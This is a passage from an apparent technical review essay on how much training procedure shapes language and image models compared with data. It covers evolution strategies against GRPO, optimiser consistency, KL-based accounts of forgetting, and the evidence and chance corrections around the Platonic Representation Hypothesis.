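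Yet the two solutions are linearly connected. Hoy and colleagues mixed the two models' final weights in several proportions, and accuracy on the four tasks stayed close to or above the level expected from the original models. Those models differ by 4.5 points on MMLU, which shows why connectivity is weak evidence of similarity.

These differences count against the loss-only version of the claim, with reward in place of loss. A defender of Betker could answer that nothing in the post-training data required the model to keep its general knowledge.

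### A random walk on a plateau

Hoy and colleagues explain all of this with one idea: for a given task, almost every direction in the space of weights is flat, meaning that small movements along it don't affect the reward. In a flat direction the rewards are unrelated to the noise. A single step changes the weight by (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ, which has a variance of α²/N, because the squares of N standardised rewards add up to N. Successive steps are independent, so their variances add. Over T steps and d flat directions, the expected squared distance is

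α²Td / N

The runs used α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 steps per task, on about 4 billion weights. For one task, the formula gives a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of about 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. For all 400 steps, it gives a distance of 173, and the measured distance was 173.0. Nearly all the movement is therefore a random walk, with a small useful component.

GRPO follows the gradient, which is zero in flat directions, so it does not move along them. This explains both the difference in distance and the right angle between the two changes. It also explains the connectivity, because the straight line between the solutions runs almost entirely through flat directions. The mathematics is simplified, treating the reward surface as a bowl that curves in only a few directions and GRPO as gradient descent without noise.

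*How Low Can You Go* (2026) also suggests that few directions matter. GRPO improved a 7-billion-weight model's score on a mathematics test by 6.9 points when it adjusted only four numbers, and by 16.9 points when it adjusted 256. Training a LoRA addition with 81 million weights improved the score by 28.5 points.

The random walk can do harm because some directions that are flat for the trained task are not flat for other tasks. Hoy and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model sits on a wide plateau of general ability, and that moving far enough in any direction leaves it. As a check, they moved the weights in random directions, and accuracy on the general tests fell much as it did along the direction found by evolution strategies.

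### Does moving further mean forgetting more?

An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), also attributed forgetting to the size of the weight changes. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They compared evolution strategies with GRPO on four models, using equal computing power. Evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, but performance on tasks outside the training set mostly held up. The researchers attribute the earlier result to overfitting, since it came from one small training set and one held-out benchmark.

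They also took models trained with evolution strategies and reset the smallest weight changes to zero. Accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable until they removed a large majority of the changes, as one would expect if most of them were useless. The largest changes were mainly in attention and in the layers that rescale the network's activity. Hoy and colleagues found the clearest departures from a random walk in those same rescaling layers.

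The disagreement about forgetting is unresolved. Hoy and colleagues used only 200 questions per task, so overfitting may have contributed to their results too. Both a random walk and overfitting would do more damage with more steps, so the damage from longer training is consistent with either explanation.

Ba and colleagues did find a consistent difference in how the models answer. On four mathematics tests, GRPO raised the share of problems a 1.5-billion-weight model solved in a single try from 47.7% to 52.9%, while evolution strategies raised it to 49.9%. With 32 tries per problem, the GRPO model solved 78.0% and the evolution strategies model 78.9%, compared with 77.4% before training. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on answers that already work, so a single try is more likely to succeed but repeated tries are more alike.

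Which model is more capable therefore depends on how many tries each is allowed. The gap at 32 tries is small, though, and variety helps more than it should on some of the other tests. GPQA, for example, has four options per question, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 32 tries more than 99.9% of the time.

### Fine-tuning with the optimiser used in pretraining

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* compared two optimisers, AdamW and Muon, on models that learn from fixed examples instead of rewards. The researchers pretrained one version of GPT-2 small with each optimiser on 8 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned each version with both optimisers on three datasets, covering mathematics, instructions and code, trying several learning rates and saving intermediate checkpoints. For each fine-tuning optimiser, they plotted the best available trade-offs between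 loss on the new task, which measures learning, and loss on the original web text, which measures forgetting.

On all three datasets, the AdamW and Muon models each had a better trade-off when fine-tuned with the optimiser used to pretrain them. The Muon model had a slightly lower pretraining loss (2.974 against 3.010), but that can't explain why the preferred optimiser switches, because each comparison holds the starting model fixed and changes only the fine-tuning optimiser. The paper shows the effect as curves and doesn't give a single figure for its size. A test with Llama-2-7B, which was pretrained with AdamW, also favoured AdamW, but there was no Muon-trained model of suitable size to test the opposite case.

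The proposed explanation starts from an approximation. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, and x is the activity that enters the layer on pretraining text, the increase in pretraining loss is roughly proportional to the average of

‖ΔW x‖²

AdamW keeps the individual entries of ΔW at similar sizes. If no entry exceeds c and the input x has length 1, an output can change by at most c when all the activity is in one unit, but by up to 10c when it is spread evenly over 100 units. AdamW's updates can therefore change outputs less when activity is concentrated in a few units, and models pretrained with AdamW have more concentrated activity than models pretrained with Muon. Muon limits how far ΔW can stretch any input, and this limit is the same however widely the activity is spread. The researchers prove that matching the pretraining optimiser gives a nearly optimal trade-off, under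 assumptions about activity that they say may be rather strong.

Muon's better pretraining did not always lead to better results after post-training. When each optimiser was used for both stages, Muon was clearly ahead on instructions, slightly ahead on code and slightly behind on mathematics. To find out why, the researchers trained new models on text in which about half the passages had scrambled word order. They then tested how often a model could exactly reproduce the next eight tokens of a training passage.

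| Optimiser | Final training loss | Intact passages (%) | Scrambled passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.143 | 44.8 | 12.2 |
| AdamW | 1.440 | 49.8 | 7.0 |
| SGD | 2.310 | 60.3 | 1.3 |

The model with the lowest loss was the worst at continuing ordinary text, because more of its learning went to passages it could only memorise. All three models saw the same data, so the optimiser affected which part of it they learned. The test used passages from the training set, so it measured memory for ordinary text more than skill with language.

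### Who writes the training examples

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning seem to differ in procedure, but they also differ in data. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers that people or other models wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a different model on a robot task. They trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare ones that were equally accurate on the new task. Models trained with GRPO kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while supervised models lost a good deal of theirs, especially when the new task was mathematics.

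One experiment used a small version of the problem to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data. A network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all count as correct. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the network assigns probabilities of 50% to 4, 9% to 8, 1% to 0, and 40% to the odd digits combined. It can become perfectly accurate by dropping the odd digits and scaling up the rest, to about 83%, 15% and 2%. The KL divergence from the original predictions is then ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. Training on a supervised dataset that labels every even digit as 0 also leads to perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6.

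Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the correct solution closest to the starting model in this sense. Reinforcement learning samples answers that the model already gives and shifts probability among them, whereas supervised training moves the model toward the labels, even if those are far from its own answers.

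They measured forgetting by the network's accuracy on clothing photographs, which it had learned to classify earlier. The divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58%, which supports Ba and colleagues' view that distance alone doesn't cause forgetting. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

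Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning itself. In this small setting, the apparent effect of the algorithm was due to the training examples.

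An experiment on the science questions supports the same conclusion. A model trained only on its own correct answers forgot roughly as little as one trained with GRPO, while a model trained on right and wrong answers from outside sources forgot roughly as much as one trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. These results count against an explanation from other researchers, who had attributed reinforcement learning's advantage to its use of wrong answers as negative examples.

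This favours Betker's emphasis on data, as long as "data" includes the answers a model writes during training. It doesn't obviously extend to evolution strategies, which also learn from answers written by the model or its noisy copies. After the first task in Hoy and colleagues' sequence, GRPO had changed the model's Countdown answers more than evolution strategies had (a KL divergence of 0.38 against 0.21), but evolution strategies had changed its answers more on each of the other three tasks. MMLU accuracy was still the same for both methods at that stage, so these side effects did not yet amount to a difference in forgetting. They do suggest that divergence on the new task may be a poor guide to changes elsewhere when two methods move the weights so differently.

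## Similarities among models trained by different recipes

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that changed one part of training at a time. Another approach is to take existing models trained by different recipes and measure how similar they are. If models with different optimisers, sizes and architectures turn out alike, that seems to support Betker's impression that they all converge to the same point.

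Models compared in this design always have something in common, and anything they share could explain their resemblance. Language models from different companies, for example, are usually transformers trained to predict the next token on partly overlapping text. The causes of differences between models are just as hard to identify. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that similarity between models depended on their architecture, but notes that architecture and objective are correlated with training data.

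### Image classifiers on a common path

In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) avoided part of this problem by training the models themselves. They trained 2,296 configurations on the CIFAR-10 photographs, combining several architectures with three optimisers (SGD, a version of SGD with momentum, and Adam), various batch sizes and learning rates, and ten random seeds. Some runs used weight decay or altered copies of the images. They saved each run at about 70 points during training, which gave 151,407 models.

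To compare two models, they looked at the probabilities p and q that the models gave to each class, and averaged the Bhattacharyya distance over all images:

−ln Σ √(p q)

The sum runs over the classes. If one model gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and another gives each 50%, the distance between them is 0.11. The distance from a model to the correct labels is half its cross-entropy loss.

They then looked for a map with few dimensions that reproduced the distances between all the models. The predictions on the training images have 450,000 dimensions, but a three-dimensional map reproduced the distances with an error of 24%. A 50-dimensional map had an error of 2%. On new images, the error of the three-dimensional map rose to 37%. A smaller experiment on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, gave a similar result.

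Some of this arises because every run starts by giving all classes similar probabilities and, if it succeeds, ends close to the correct labels. Much of the distance between two saved models therefore reflects how far each has progressed toward those labels, and the first dimension of the map mainly tracks the loss. Mao and colleagues attribute the result partly to the common starting point and partly to structure in the data. They suggest that all the networks fit the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last.

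A fairer comparison is between models that have made equal progress in training. Mao and colleagues measured progress along the shortest path from giving every class equal probability to predicting the correct labels. This measure closely follows training error, so comparing runs at equal progress is nearly the same as comparing them at equal loss. At equal progress, architecture best predicted how far apart two runs were, followed by the optimiser and batch size. Among convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, the runs trained with Adam formed a separate group. In the other architectures, different optimisers produced similar paths.

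The models were only roughly similar. Even within a group of related architectures, models at equal progress were about 0.1 apart on average, nearly the distance between 90% and 50% in the example above. Some models were far from the common path and had worse losses than a model that gives every class the same probability. About 35% of these came from early in SGD runs with large batches, and about 55% came from later in runs with Adam.

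The experiment provides evidence of low path dependence. Networks that had first learned random labels started with very different predictions, but their predictions soon followed the same path as those of the other networks. But the weights from runs with different seeds did not lie in a shared low-dimensional set.

On new images, networks with the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes whatever their optimiser, while networks with different architectures tended to make different ones. The median test error ranged from 9.6% for a large residual network, which has skip connections, to 39.7% for networks without any built-in image structure, although both fitted nearly all the training images. These results are consistent with Betker's claim about optimisers but contradict his claim about architecture. However, the range of optimisers was narrow. Natural gradient descent would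 follow the shortest path to the correct labels, which was far from the path of every run.

### The order in which language models learn skills

Language models may also learn skills in the same order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) called this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis and tested it with 91 tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a string, naming a country's capital or turning "run" into "running". The other 38, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", chained simple steps together.

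The models came from four public families and had between 410 million and 13 billion weights. For each model, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed 80%. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

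The paper refers to nine models, but its table of correlations contains ten, including a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights that is missing from the list of models studied. That is why there are 45 pairs rather than the 36 that nine models would form.

Of the models, Amber learned mainly from ordinary language and Crystal from a mixture with a focus on code, but their correlation was still 0.87. The order therefore doesn't seem to depend on a particular dataset. It may largely reflect how hard each task is for any transformer that learns to predict text.

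The result depends on how one defines learning a skill. When Liu and colleagues instead used the checkpoint at which a model reached 50% or 80% of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to 0.53 and 0.50 respectively, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They argue that such relative thresholds are misleading, because a model whose accuracy peaks at 20% reaches half its best at 10%, when it still can't do the task. That is reasonable, but fixed thresholds raise the correlation between models that fail at the same hard tasks, since all the tasks a model never learns tie for last place.

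Models usually learned individual steps before tasks that chain them together. In 54 of 76 checks, they learned the combined task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 they learned it before one part, and in three before both.

Models that learn skills in the same order can still differ greatly in when they learn them and how good they become. Even Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds learned to copy a string at very different points in training. Liu and colleagues also did not vary the optimiser alone, so the correlations can't separate its effect from those of model size and data.

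### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest claim of convergence. It proposes that the internal representations of networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are two kinds of shadow cast by the same world.

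The main evidence comes from comparing image models with language models on 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, the comparison takes the ten other pictures that the image model represents most similarly. It then takes the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to the picture's own caption, and counts how many belong to the same ten pictures. Unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours. The actual overlap was higher, and it increased with the capability of the language model.

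*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations can't converge to reality, because reality is not a representation. Whether models converge with each other is a separate question, and the answer depends on the measure. With CKA, Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend toward convergence.

### How much similarity is due to chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more alike merely because they are larger. One reason is width. Suppose one shuffles the captions, so that they no longer belong to their pictures. The average CKA is then

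√(r₁r₂) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of pairs and r₁ and r₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions along which the two layers' activity varies. With 1,024 pairs and an effective dimension of 100 in both models, chance alone gives a CKA of 0.10. With 300 it gives 0.29. The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width.

Depth has a similar effect. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances of a high score. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer models allow 1,600.

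To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs 200 times and recalculated the highest score each time. They then rescaled the real score so that anything below the top 5% of shuffled scores counts as zero:

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

The correction lowers a raw score of 0.5 to 0.29 when the threshold is 0.3. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, it reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with image models on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are.

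Gröger and colleagues describe this as a refinement of the original hypothesis and call it Aristotelian because Aristotle, Plato's student, wrote about relations between things. Two models that share all distances must also share neighbours, but they can share neighbours without sharing distances.

### Similar representations, different answers

Some of the similarity between trained language models may come from the transformer architecture rather than from a common objective or common data. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA was 0.612 between the trained models and 0.864 between untrained versions of them with random weights.

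This result shows that a high CKA by itself is not evidence that models learned the same things. Training may still teach them something in common. The untrained models may agree because they all carry forward crude properties of the text, which training then replaces with something more useful.

Similar representations also did not lead to similar answers. In the middle layers, CKA averaged 0.951 on problems that two models answered differently and 0.906 on problems that they answered the same way. The models' representations were more alike on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation, so models that succeed have to work similarly.

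Usama and Chang also split each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict whether its answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that the models read problems in similar ways but reason about them differently. Part of the drop could also come from how the models prepare their output, since they use different vocabularies and answer formats.

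The comparisons of hard and easy problems used only about 200 problems per group and did not subtract chance similarity, which is larger with fewer inputs. With 200 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 gives a CKA of 0.5 by chance. A measure based on shared neighbours is less affected by this, and it gave differences in the same direction, both between hard and easy problems and between trained and untrained models.

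Newer evidence suggests that representations in different models can also have similar effects on what the models output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. After a single rotation, these directions mostly matched between image and language models. Adding a word's rotated direction from a text-only model to another model's activity for part of an image changed which object that model reported there. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it comes from an intervention, but it concerns naming words and objects, not reasoning.

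### How the choice of measure decides the verdict

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that studies of the hypothesis disagree largely because their tests differ in strength. The strictest test requires two models to agree on all distances between inputs. A weaker one requires them only to rank the distances in the same order, and a still weaker one requires only that each input have the same nearest neighbours in both models. If one model's distances are the squares of another's, the two have identical neighbours, but their CKA can be below 1.

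The measured similarity also depends on the number of inputs. Among 256 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture may have little in common with it, while among 16,384 they are likely to be close matches. As Shi and colleagues increased the number of pictures over this range, the median overlap between image and language models fell from 9.1% to 0.85%. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, from 3.9% to 0.06%, so the models still agreed far more than unrelated ones would.

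Pairs of image models lost less of their overlap, with a median loss of about 58%. Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds lost about 4%. Models trained by the same recipe therefore share fine detail, whereas image and language models share mainly coarse structure.

The correction for chance can also create or remove a trend. When the score is the highest over all layers, the correction must subtract a threshold that depends on the layers with the most effective dimensions. In the LLaMA family, this changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, though with only three sizes. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend had the same direction before and after correction in all four families they studied. They therefore consider it open whether models converge on distances as well as neighbours.

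The evidence from neighbour overlap is not entirely secure either. In another model family, BLOOMZ, Shi and colleagues found that both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with model size when they first clipped extreme values in the data, as Huh and colleagues had done, but fell with model size when they did not.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) defends a form of global agreement, based on comparing the shortest network of links that joins all the inputs in each model. Larger models shared more of these links. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly reflects local agreement.

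### The parts that data and procedure each decide

When models trained by different recipes turn out similar, that is good evidence that the data and objective constrain much of what they learn. Experiments that vary the data and objective strengthen the case. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) varied how much the models' datasets and tasks overlapped. Usama and Chang cite it as showing that both kinds of overlap make representations more similar.

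*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a possible mechanism for such similarities, using artificial languages that share high-level grammar rules but differ in the lower-level ones. The best possible method for predicting the next token in these languages computes a series of intermediate results, which one can calculate exactly and treat as the layers of a network. One can then work out from the structure of the languages alone which parts of the representations should match.

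*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) divides a representation into a signal common to all models, a bias from the architecture and training procedure, and noise from limited data. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as expected if representations of rare words are noisier. Subtracting each model's average representation consistently increased the agreement, which suggests that part of the bias is a simple shift. The rest of the bias may matter more, and a similarity score can't separate the optimiser's effect from the architecture's.

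Similarity among models, however strong, cannot show that the training procedure is irrelevant. Most published models are trained with a fairly narrow range of procedures, so their similarity is weak evidence about procedures outside that range. Similarity scores, like the loss, are averages that can hide rare differences. The procedure may also determine the properties that a given measure ignores.

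Shi and colleagues demonstrate this last possibility in a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. In the simplest case, the encoder multiplies the input by a weight e and the decoder multiplies the code by a weight w, so the reconstruction is perfect whenever ew = 1. Gradient descent with tiny steps never changes e² − w². If training starts at e = 2 and w = 0, it ends at about e = 2.06 and w = 0.49. If both weights start at 0.1, both end at 1. The two networks produce identical outputs, but the codes for any two different inputs are about twice as far apart in the first network.

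With a longer code, a random start stretches some directions more than others, so two runs can differ in which inputs they place close together. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of such networks by plain gradient descent and tested whether they matched on neighbours, distances and CKA, within tolerances chosen in advance. None of the 48 pairs passed any test at any dataset size, and neither did any of 500 pairs trained on effectively unlimited data. With weight decay or small initial weights, pairs matched reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples.

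With that many examples, the code preserves the same directions of the input under every training procedure. In this network, the data determine what information the code keeps, and how the code arranges it depends on the training procedure.

Image classifiers only partly followed this pattern. Weight decay removed a source of disagreement between runs about distances, as the theory predicts. But with 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of networks trained without weight decay still agreed on neighbours, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that such networks would not do so reliably.
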